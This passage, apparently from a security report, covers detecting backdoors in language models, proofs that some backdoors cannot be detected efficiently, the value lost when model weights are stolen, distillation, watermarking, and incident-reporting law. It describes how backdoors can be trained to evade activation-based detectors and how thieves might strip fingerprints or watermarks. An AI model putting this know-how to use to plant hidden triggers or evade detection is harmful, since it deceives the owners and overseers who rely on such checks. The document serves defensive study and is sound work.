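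The same paper cites simple detectors that use a model's intermediate values to recognise when it is about to misbehave. Given a triggered prompt and a normal one, they would rate the triggered prompt as more suspicious over 99 percent of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also reports almost perfect recognition of triggers in 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models that switched from English to French or German. But the internal signals that identified a trigger did not always control the behaviour, so suppressing them might not disable the backdoor.

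An attacker who expects such a detector can train the backdoor to keep the intermediate values looking normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a different kind of detector that was still nearly perfect on a model trained this way. All of these detectors can find a backdoor only when a prompt triggers it, so they could help an owner monitor a live service but can't establish beforehand that a model has no backdoor.

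### How well the 2026 scanners work

A scanner tries to find a backdoor before anyone uses the trigger. Most scanners need access to the weights, and in the AiP experiment with traffic signs, only the white-box tool found the planted backdoors.

#### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft's scanner relies on models memorising some of their training data, including the examples used to train in the backdoor. It prompts the model with the markers that separate messages in a chat, which can make the model reproduce parts of those examples. It then picks out suspicious phrases and tests each one. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer unusually predictable. Incomplete versions of a trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

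Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, it found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The backdoored models always gave the same answer to the trigger. In a harder test with six models that responded to the trigger by writing insecure code, it found a working trigger in most of them.

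Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If the scanner wrongly flagged one clean model in five, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 13:

0.8¹³ = 0.055

The rate matters a great deal to someone who scans a large public collection. Suppose 10 of 10,000 models have backdoors, and a scanner finds 88 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of clean models. On average, it would flag:

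10 × 0.88 = about 9 backdoored models

9,990 × 0.01 = about 100 clean models

More than nine in ten alarms would be false. An alarm would be more informative for an owner who checks one model after a break-in and already has reason to suspect tampering.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) casts doubt on the scanner's first step. Its test used a model whose backdoor responded to prompts that showed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. This may be a harder case than Microsoft had in mind, since the trigger was a way of writing and not a fixed phrase. The model also wrote without the chat markers that Microsoft uses.

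#### Other ways of searching

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They tested whether a defender who had the weights and knew what kind of bad behaviour to look for could recover the triggers. Three gradient-based methods, including GCG, found ordinary jailbreaks but never a trigger.

A simpler method tested about 24,000 tokens plus the real trigger, and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. It picked out the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but a real defender wouldn't know to include the trigger in the test. A defender could try every single token, but the trigger could be a phrase, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ five-token phrases.

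Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. But they noticed that poisoned models often became easier to jailbreak in general, so an unexplained rise in successful jailbreaks could be a reason to investigate.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scanner that examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. In tests, it flagged every backdoored model, but also two of six clean models because they had been trained with a different setting. Correcting for the size of the changes removed both false alarms. The tests used small models, and for one model family the alarm threshold depended on a single clean example. The scanner also needs the weights from before fine-tuning, which is another reason to keep them.

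*SpecGuard* (2026) looks for signs of a backdoor while the model is running. Some services save time by using a small model to guess the next tokens and having the large model accept or reject them. If a trigger makes the large model behave strangely, the large model rejects more of the guesses. In the main tests, at most 0.3 percent of triggered requests looked normal. False alarms came mostly from short answers. The method can fail if the small model has the same backdoor, and an intruder who can write to the model store may be able to replace both models.

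### Backdoors that nobody can detect efficiently

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors can't be detected by any practical test. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes, such as adjusting the last digits of the amount.

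Under the paper's definition, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient method can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. A method is efficient if its running time stays manageable as the problem gets larger. The two main results make different assumptions about what the tester can see.

#### When the tester can only ask questions

The first result applies to any model that sorts inputs into categories. The trainer adds a hidden check for a digital signature. If h(x) is the honest model's answer to input x, written as 1 for "approve" and −1 for "reject", the backdoored model works roughly like this:

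- if part of x is a valid signature for the rest, the answer is −h(x)
- otherwise, the answer is h(x)

The bank would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. The proof assumes that nobody can forge one efficiently without the key, and much of internet security relies on the same assumption. Even someone who has seen several altered applications can't use them to make a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that such a backdoor can survive further training.

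#### When the tester can see the weights

The second result is more surprising because the bank can examine the weights and the training data and still not find the backdoor. The trainer uses the correct data and method but secretly chooses the supposedly random numbers that training starts with, so that they contain a hidden pattern only the trainer can use.

The proof covers two simple kinds of model. One applies random wave functions to the input and learns how to combine the results. The other is a neural network with a single hidden layer of random weights. In each case, finding the pattern would mean solving a mathematical problem that experts believe no efficient method can solve, though nobody has proved this.

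#### What this means for language models

The second result does not cover large language models, which have many layers and learn nearly all of their weights. The first can apply to complicated models, but only when the tester can't look inside, because someone with the weights and code might notice the part that checks signatures. Neither result implies that the backdoors in the scanner tests are undetectable, and the scanners found many of them.

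Despite the proofs, an owner with a trusted copy from before the tampering can also detect the change by comparing file hashes, even if nobody can work out what the new weights do. The results are more worrying for a company that receives a finished model from someone it doesn't trust. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that such a company could supply the random numbers used in training and require proof that the trainer used them, but producing the proof would take considerably more computing than the training.

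*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a common kind of backdoor can't have this protection. In this kind, the attacker influences training only through the labels on poisoned examples, which teach the model a rule for which inputs should set off the backdoor. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender who has the weights and an equal number of labelled examples can learn it too, by repeating the attacker's training. Choosing a rule too hard for the defender to learn wouldn't help the attacker, because the model couldn't learn it either.

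Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. The attacker and the defender both succeeded as they used more examples when the secret rule was simple, but neither did better than chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

The defender still has to obtain the labelled examples, and someone who doesn't suspect a backdoor won't have any. The proof also doesn't apply to an intruder who can write to the model store, because that person can change the weights directly. Kaneko notes that Draguns and colleagues hid a backdoor in a language model's weights this way in 2024. Kaneko's result is therefore more reassuring about poisoned training data than about a break-in at the model store.

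### Evidence from real intrusions

The evidence for these attacks comes from researchers who tampered with models they controlled. None of the recent break-ins is a confirmed case of an outside intruder planting a backdoor. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, and neither Wiz nor Kovacs reported any real attack using the Triton flaws.

That is weak evidence about how often it happens, because an owner without a clean copy may have no reason to look for a backdoor until someone uses the trigger. On the other hand, researchers can make repeated attempts on their own machines, where no one is trying to stop them. An intruder would have to get the altered model past the owner's checks, then either find a way to send it the trigger or choose one that ordinary users would type unprompted.

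## How much commercial and strategic value does the owner lose?

The owner of a stolen model usually loses much less than it spent on training, because it still has the model and free alternatives tend to catch up within months. The loss could be far greater if the thief also learns how to build the next model, or if a rival state gains an ability while hardly anyone else has it.

### Four measures of loss

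There are at least four ways to put a size on the loss:

- what the owner spent on training the model
- what a rival saves by taking it instead of building or finding something similar
- what revenue the owner loses because other people have the copy
- how much of its lead a company or country gives up, in months

The cost of training a model can differ greatly from what a thief saves by stealing it and from what the owner loses. Suppose a company spends $500 million on training, and a criminal group steals the weights to write phishing emails. The group saves only what an equally useful model would have cost it, which may be nothing if an open-weight model writes good enough emails. The owner loses a few subscriptions at most, and its lead over competitors doesn't shrink. If a foreign competitor steals the same weights, it might save hundreds of millions of dollars and cut that lead by several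 months.

### Why training cost is a poor measure

The owner loses what it can no longer earn or do because of the theft. Training cost would be a fair measure if the thief destroyed every copy, because the owner would have to train the model again. But a thief who only copies the weights leaves the owner with a working model, and the owner had spent the training money before the theft.

Training cost also tends to overstate what a rival saves, because matching an existing model gets cheaper over time. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, write that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Over a year, the improvement is:

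2^(12 ÷ 8) = about 2.8 times

At that rate, a training run that needed $100 million of computing a year ago would need about $35 million today, even without better chips. That rate is based on language models from 2012 to 2023, so the current rate may be different.

A more recent comparison supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148.2, close to the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computation as training Kimi K2.5, though it calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. A company in Moonshot's position that had stolen GPT-5 would have gained nearly six months and saved roughly the cost of Kimi K2.5, rather than the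 cost of GPT-5.

A rival that can't get enough AI chips is an exception. The theft would give it a model it couldn't match by training its own, however much it spent.

### An estimate in which the value falls

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose weights are private, by an average of four months. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had put the lag at three months and 7 points.

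Once a free model is as good as the stolen one, the copy saves a rival very little. Suppose that on the day the owner releases a model, having it instead of the best open-weight model is worth $100 million a month to a rival. Suppose also that this advantage shrinks in a straight line and reaches zero when the open models catch up. If the rival steals the model on release day and uses it for d months, and the lag is L months, the copy is worth:

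value = $100 million × (d − d² ÷ 2L)

With two months of use and a four-month lag, that comes to:

$100 million × (2 − 4 ÷ 8) = $150 million

How long the rival can use the copy may depend on when the owner discovers the theft. Discovery doesn't disable the copy, but a company that sells a service openly might have to withdraw it once the owner can take it to court. If the rival stops on the day of discovery, the results are:

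| Lag of open-weight models | Found after 1 month | Found after 2 months | Found after 4 months | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $88 million | $150 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| 7 months | $93 million | $171 million | $286 million | $350 million |
| 12 months | $96 million | $183 million | $333 million | $600 million |

The lag hardly matters if the owner discovers the theft within a month, but tripling the lag triples the value if the owner never does. With a four-month lag, discovering the theft after four months is no better by this measure than never discovering it. The last column best fits an intelligence service or criminal group that uses the copy in secret, because it would probably keep using it after discovery.

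The date of the theft matters just as much. With a four-month lag, a model stolen two months after release is worth only $50 million. If the advantage is already $100 million a month, a model stolen from a store of unreleased checkpoints two months before release is worth $400 million. A hidden transfer that began on release day and took 188 days would finish after a four-month advantage had run out.

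The $100 million figure is invented, and real progress comes in jumps when someone releases a new model. The table also shows the rival's gain, which is different from the owner's loss. If a quarter of a $200 million gain came from customers who would otherwise have paid the owner, the owner would lose about $50 million.

### A benchmark lag is not a commercial lag

Four months is an average over many kinds of task. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on those tests. The lag was about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of furniture assembly. A stolen model would therefore keep its advantage longer in some uses than in others.

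The lag is also backward-looking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures how much earlier a closed model reached the same score as each open model. On the index it uses, which is a different one, GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months before. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60. A thief who stole Claude Fable 5 that month would have kept an advantage until an open model reached 60, and the 3.4 months are only a rough guide to how long that would take.

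More importantly, a model can do well on benchmarks and still be too unreliable for a business to depend on. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's open-weight R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement over it in January 2025. That is surely too sweeping. By contrast, they consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that have brought Anthropic most of its growth.

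The commercial lag may therefore be longer than four months for difficult work. It could be shorter for simple work, since a company that only wants to summarise emails can switch as soon as a free model does that well enough. An owner would estimate its own loss better by asking which customers would leave, and what they would switch to, than by comparing ECI scores.

### What the thief still lacks

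A rival with the weights still has to build a business around them. Running a very popular service takes tens of thousands of processors, and a company with that many can probably train good models of its own. The rival would also have to win customers, and businesses want support, contracts and some assurance that the service will still exist next year. That assurance is hard to give when a court could order the rival to stop using the model.

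The stolen copy also lacks any improvements the owner makes after the theft. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, GPT-5.4 from March 2026 and GPT-5.5 from April 2026. Someone who stole GPT-5.2 at its release would have been 4.5 points behind OpenAI's newest model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) less than five months later. The thief could fine-tune the copy for particular tasks, but most of the knowledge needed to build a successor is not in the weights.

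### The know-how to build the next model

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They note that access to a model's weights can reveal some of the methods behind it. For example, a thief might learn how the developer arranged the layers, but would find it much harder to work out which training data the developer chose or which experiments failed.

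A thief may not need to enter a server to get these insights, because they can be in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. Their report lists 44 ways to obtain the insights, in nine categories, and RAND's earlier report listed 38 ways to obtain weights. These counts don't measure risk, but experts in the newer study rated spying through people as highly feasible even for the least capable class of attacker.

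Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of a terabyte of weights, but they are useless when the secret is a method that can be described in a sentence. As the main defence, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people or machines hold a complete method. This becomes disruptive at the higher of the report's five security levels, where a developer would have to restrict remote work, travel and communication. Researchers make progress partly by talking to each other, so a company that protects its lead this way could slow its own work.

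#### The intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum

In early 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology, and took details of how its AI systems were designed. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, citing The New York Times, says the intruder is not believed to have reached training data, algorithms or customer data.

OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach that April but did not tell the public, reasoning that no customer or partner had lost data and that the intruder seemed to be an individual without government ties. Leopold Aschenbrenner was among the OpenAI employees who worried about the company's security. He argued that a state such as China could have broken in just as easily.

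This loss is very hard to price. OpenAI kept all the knowledge it had before, and the value of the discussions depended on whether the reader could use them. A hobbyist might have gained nothing, but an engineer at a rival company might have learned which of two approaches worked and saved months of experiments, and OpenAI would have had no way to tell.

#### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding's theft of trade secrets from Google, where he was a software engineer, is better documented because the case went to trial. Starting in May 2022, Ding copied confidential files to a personal cloud account for about a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. At the trial, prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages describing Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Ding had taken plans for the machines that train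 models, rather than a trained model.

In 2023 Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that mentions experience with Google's computing platform and says "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Replicating it proved much harder than that suggests. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge, Vince Chhabria, called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding's lawyers also cited the judge's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product.

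In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit reports that he was also fined $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500.

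The lawyers argued about the same measurement problem. According to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), the defence argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors couldn't show Ding meant to cause financial harm. It therefore put the normal sentence at zero to six months. Chhabria started from the same range but sentenced Ding above it, saying it did not fully reflect how serious the theft was.

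The US government seems to put a higher value on what Ding took. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, including MiraclePlus, a start-up investor that the department says gave Zhisuan early funding. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, and that Zhisuan developed software to help train AI models. According to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), the Justice Department is appealing against the espionage ruling.

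Ding's failure is only weak evidence that stolen know-how is harmless. He was one engineer with a struggling start-up, and a large company with chips, money and experienced staff might have made much better use of the same documents.

### Distillation

A rival can also gain from a model without breaking in, by training its own model on that model's answers. OWASP calls this model exfiltration, but the usual name is distillation. Developers often use it legitimately to turn their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is contentious.

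Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service and its restrictions on where people may use Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach, so a single account might not have looked unusual.

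*Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Much of the activity involved coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1 percent of the total, though a small set of well-chosen answers can still be useful.

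These are Anthropic's accusations against three competitors, and outsiders can't check them against the company's account records. Even if every number is right, people may disagree about how wrong the conduct was. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation in a long debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

Distillation is cheap compared with training a leading model. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens and the service charged $10 per million tokens, both of which are assumptions, the answers would have cost:

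16,000,000 × 10,000 = 160 billion tokens

160,000 × $10 = $1.6 million

A rival that uses distillation would still have to do most of the training itself, because pretraining a large model takes trillions of tokens. Distillation improves a model that the rival already has.

| | Stolen weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival gets | An exact copy | A better version of its own model, usually still weaker than the original |
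| What it needs first | A way to reach the weights and take them out | Accounts, a capable model and the computers to train it |
| Can the owner stop it? | Not once the copy is out | It can close the accounts, but the rival keeps the answers it has collected |
| What the rival learns about building models | Some methods, from studying the weights | Little directly, though its own engineers gain practice |

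For a developer with good engineers, distillation may be a better choice than stealing weights, because it produces a model the developer understands and can keep improving, and it doesn't require breaking into anything. Having this alternative limits how much stolen weights are worth to such a company. They would be worth more to someone who has no good model to improve, or who needs the abilities that distillation fails to pass on.

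### Could one theft erase a national lead?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that losing algorithmic insights could wipe out advantages that took years and billions of dollars to build. This is most plausible when the thief is a state or large company that has everything except the methods. An efficiency improvement can benefit every model the thief trains afterwards, so the insight goes out of date more slowly than a set of weights. The advantage still fades when others discover or publish the same idea.

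A country could also lose its lead in a field where months matter, even if only the weights were stolen. A state that stole the best closed model for hacking could break into networks during the six or seven months before open-weight models caught up, and keep its access long after the stolen model was obsolete. The declining-value estimate counts only what the model is worth each month, so it leaves out the lasting results of using it.

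One reason to worry less is that rivals are close behind anyway. They can download a model that is only months behind, train on the outputs of a better one, hire experienced researchers or make the same discoveries themselves. China's commerce ministry attributes the country's progress to long-term research and investment, not stolen trade secrets, according to Associated Press. The ministry has an obvious interest in saying so, but a theft of weights isn't needed to explain a four-month lag.

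However, if distillation has helped open-weight developers keep up, as Anthropic's accusations suggest, blocking it could increase their lag and make stolen weights more valuable. The lag would also matter more if these developers stopped publishing their best models. Alibaba already offers some of its models, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, only as a hosted service.

The evidence suggests that an owner selling a chatbot or coding assistant would lose relatively little, because most of its customers would stay and its next model would soon be better than the stolen one. The loss could be much greater if the stolen model were able to do most of the work of AI research. A thief with enough computing power could then use the copy to develop a successor, and would depend less on the know-how that the weights don't contain.

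## What can the owner do after a theft?

After a theft, the owner can secure its servers much as it would after any other break-in, but it can't recall or repair the stolen copy. Changing the live model makes the copy less useful for attacking the service, and a mark hidden in the weights may help the owner prove where a copy came from. The law helps mainly against people a court can find and reach. Two US state laws require a report only once a theft has led to serious harm, while under a European code of practice the owner should report a theft within five days.

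### Which of the usual steps still work

Security teams typically respond to a break-in in six steps:

| Step | Effect on the owner's systems | Effect on the stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Contain: disconnect affected machines | Stops further theft or tampering | None, unless the transfer is still under way |
| Revoke: replace passwords and keys | Locks the intruder out | None, because the copy runs without them |
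| Patch: fix the flaw that let the intruder in | Closes that route | None, because the owner can't update the thief's computer |
| Restore: rebuild servers from clean files | Removes malicious code and altered weights | None |
| Notify: tell customers and authorities | Lets them protect their own accounts and data | May warn the people whom a thief would target |
| Monitor: watch for further activity | May show that the intruder has returned | May show that someone is using the copy |

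Containment can still prevent the loss if the thief is sending the weights out slowly. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it. In one of their examples, the thief compresses the weights and hides them in text, and the theft takes 188 days. An owner who noticed after three weeks would have lost about 11 percent of the file. With an unrestricted transfer, the thief would have the whole file almost immediately, so noticing after three weeks would be too late.

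Rebuilding a server destroys any evidence of the intrusion held in its memory. Before rebuilding, the owner should save the logs and a memory dump, even though the dump creates another copy of the secrets in memory. Investigators could use a tool such as AiP to recover the model that was running and check it for tampering.

The owner has to replace every credential the intruder could have read, including any that show no sign of misuse. Before restoring a model, the owner also needs a clean reference copy to compare it with.

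### Changing the live model

A thief can use the stolen copy to practice attacks on the live service, so the owner has good reason to change that service quickly. New filters and a new system prompt are the quickest changes to make. Further training takes longer, and a lightly retrained model may keep many of the old weaknesses.

The owner has the same file as the thief, so it can estimate how many of the thief's attacks would still work after retraining. Suppose its security team finds 500 inputs that get past the stolen version's refusals, and 300 of them also work on the retrained model. Roughly 60 percent of the thief's own inputs might then work too, which would suggest training the model further or replacing it. The estimate could be well off if the thief searches for inputs in a different way.

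None of this affects what the copy can do elsewhere, such as writing phishing emails or looking for software flaws. If hacking is the main worry, the owner could use the original model to search widely used software for flaws and report them to the companies that can fix them. This is one of the few ways to make the copy less dangerous, although it works only where people install the fixes.

### Recognising a copy from its answers

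An owner usually has only black-box access to a service it suspects of running its model. The owner can look for a behavioural fingerprint, a pattern of answers that an unrelated model would be unlikely to give. Some fingerprints arise on their own, such as unusual mistakes or memorised passages. The owner can also plant one before any theft by training the model to give odd answers to secret questions.

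Suppose the owner planted ten such questions, and an unrelated model would give each planted answer once in 1,000 tries. If the suspect service gives exactly three of them, the chance of a coincidence is about:

120 × 0.001³ = 0.00000012, or 1 in 8 million

There are 120 ways to choose three questions out of ten. The calculation assumes that the matches are independent, which is reasonable for arbitrary answers to secret questions but misleading for natural patterns, since two models that learned from the same text may make the same mistakes. A rival could also have picked up some of the original's habits by distilling it, without stealing the weights. A planted answer is better evidence of theft because customers never see it, so it is unlikely to end up in a rival's training data.

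A planted fingerprint is a harmless backdoor, so a thief could try to remove it with the tools that defenders use against backdoors. Gradient-based searches might miss the secret questions, but Microsoft's scanner did well on backdoors that always give the same answer, as a simple fingerprint does. Targeted latent adversarial training might remove the fingerprint even if the thief never finds the questions.

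When the owner sends a secret question to a suspect's service, the question also ends up in the operator's logs, and the operator can then block it. It therefore makes sense to keep some questions in reserve. If the thief uses the model only in private, the owner has no service to question.

### Marks in the weights

If the owner can get the suspect's weights, for example because someone has posted them online, it can check them for a watermark, a hidden message that the owner wrote into the weights before the theft. If each server's copy has a different watermark, the watermark could also show which copy the thief took, and so where to look for the break-in.

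Brown and colleagues tested a 128-bit mark that records the time and origin of a layer, such as the data centre it was in. They spread the message over many weights by making tiny changes to each one in a secret pattern. The size of each change was:

change = 6σ ÷ √R

Here σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights, a measure of how much they vary, and R is the number of weights chosen. With a million weights, each change is only 0.006σ. To read one bit of the message, the owner adds up the chosen weights, reversing the sign of some according to the pattern. The marks all add in the same direction, while the ordinary values mostly cancel:

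total from the marks = 1,000,000 × 0.006σ = 6,000σ

typical total from the ordinary values = √1,000,000 × σ = 1,000σ

The mark therefore stands out, even though no single weight looks unusual. The team also calculated the direction in which a round of training would move the weights, and chose changes at right angles to it so that later training would disturb the mark less. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second on one processor once the weights were loaded.

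The researchers then fine-tuned the marked model on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3 percent of the raw bits were wrong afterward, and an error-correcting code recovered all 128 bits of the message. This is a good result for a method that requires so few resources, but they marked only one layer and assumed that other layers would behave similarly. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

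The fine-tuning was also lighter than the training a thief might do. In the same paper, the best-preserved compressed model needed repair training on 1 billion tokens, more than 800 times as many as the fine-tuning used. The mark might survive both the compression and the repair training, because small random errors in many weights would also tend to cancel, but this would need a separate test.

#### How a thief might try to remove the mark

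Adding random noise is a poor way to remove this kind of mark. To lower the ratio of mark to background from six to two, the thief would have to add noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8σ to each weight, which would almost certainly ruin the model.

Rearranging the weights looks more promising. Many models give the same answers if someone reorders the units within a layer and adjusts the connected layers to match. This would move the marked weights, so the owner's secret pattern would no longer line up with them. The owner might be able to restore the order by matching units in the suspect file to those in the reference copy, since the units would still look much the same.

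Marking each server's copy differently creates another weakness. A thief with copies from two servers could subtract one from the other, which would cancel everything except the marks and reveal which weights to alter. Each marked copy also has its own hash, so the owner has to record and check many hashes for what is otherwise one model.

Even a perfectly preserved mark shows only where a file came from. A copy that someone downloaded from a public site would have the same mark as the thief's copy.

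### What a court can do

#### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law is probably the owner's best legal option. In the United States, it protects information that is valuable because it isn't generally known, as long as the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Private weights fit that description well. A court can order the thief to stop using them and to pay damages based on the owner's loss or the thief's gain. The owner can also sue a company that bought the weights if it knew, or should have known, that they were stolen.

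To sue, the owner has to identify a defendant and find a court with power over them, which may be impossible if the thief is anonymous or works for a foreign state. A defendant could argue that the owner's security was too weak to count as reasonable. Wide publication is worse, because the weights may no longer be a secret and people who download them later may have no reason to suspect a theft.

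The owner may also recover less money than it hoped. As in Linwei Ding's case, a defendant could argue that an owner that still has its model and most of its customers has suffered no actual loss.

#### Takedown requests

If someone posts the weights on a public site, the owner can ask the site to remove them. Sites have a reason to comply, because US copyright law generally protects them from liability for what their users post if they promptly remove material after a valid notice. The person who posted the weights can object, and the site may then restore them unless the owner sues.

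A takedown request can make a model harder to find, but it doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded or are sharing directly between their computers.

These notices also depend on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright covers weights. In the US, copyright requires a human author. Engineers choose the training data and the model's design, but an automated procedure sets the individual weights. An owner could argue that the engineers' choices are creative enough, and an opponent could reply that no human wrote the weights themselves. The owner has a stronger copyright claim to any code that the thief posted with the weights.

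The Munich and London rulings on song lyrics, music and images concern whether a model contains copies of other people's work. A court could answer that either way without deciding whether the developer owns copyright in the weights. In practice, a site may remove a stolen model under its own rules without resolving whether the developer owns the copyright.

### Whom the owner has to tell

Three sets of rules mention model weights. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces California's law on frontier models. The New York State Senate (2026) publishes the amended text of the RAISE Act, New York's equivalent. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

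| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" |
| What counts | Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of the weights that results in death or bodily injury | The same | A serious cybersecurity breach, including unauthorised access to or transfer of the weights from secure storage, with no injury required |
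| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | Five days after becoming aware of the model's involvement |

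New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The commentary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the law's shorter deadline gives developers another state standard to meet while the Trump administration is pressing for a single federal law. Both states can instead accept a report made under a federal rule if they judge the rule at least as strict.

#### The injury requirement

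Because of the injury requirement, this part of the state laws doesn't require a report if nobody has yet come to harm, even if the stolen weights belong to the most capable model in the world. Both states also require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious physical injury. But read literally, this rule applies only to a "critical safety incident", and a theft that has injured nobody isn't one under the clause on weights.

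A theft could also become reportable under either law if it led to harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. If a stolen model carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, the property damage alone could qualify. New York's law doesn't count a fall in share prices as property damage.

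These laws also require large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish how they protect unreleased weights. In New York, failing to follow that plan or to report an incident can cost a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even a theft that never becomes reportable could reveal that the developer had not followed its plan.

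The public may not hear about a theft even when the developer reports it. Both states exempt individual reports from public-records requests and plan to publish only anonymous summaries.

#### What the European code asks for

The European definition covers access as well as copying, so an intruder who opened the weights without taking them could trigger a report. It doesn't mention alteration separately, but changing the weights normally requires access. The developer can't wait for proof, because the code also covers links that the developer suspects "with reasonable likelihood".

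The first report must give the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the developer's response. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Under the code, an incident is resolved once the developer has taken steps to repair the harm "if possible" and to deal with the remaining risk. A theft could therefore count as resolved while the thief still has the model.

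The code is voluntary, but the AI Act it is based on is binding. If the weights contain personal data, data protection law may require a separate notice.

### The US export rule on weights

For a time, US law also restricted sending certain weights abroad. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision from the US Congress's audit office, the Commerce Department issued a rule in January 2025 that required licences to export advanced AI chips and the weights of the most advanced models. The main date for compliance was 15 May. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists the new control on weights as 4E091 in the export classification system.

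The control had wide exceptions. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, it didn't apply to open-weight models, or to closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, even if they exceeded the 10²⁶-operation threshold. Companies headquartered in the US and certain allied countries could export other closed weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. The rule would also have imposed strict security conditions on storing the most advanced US models abroad.

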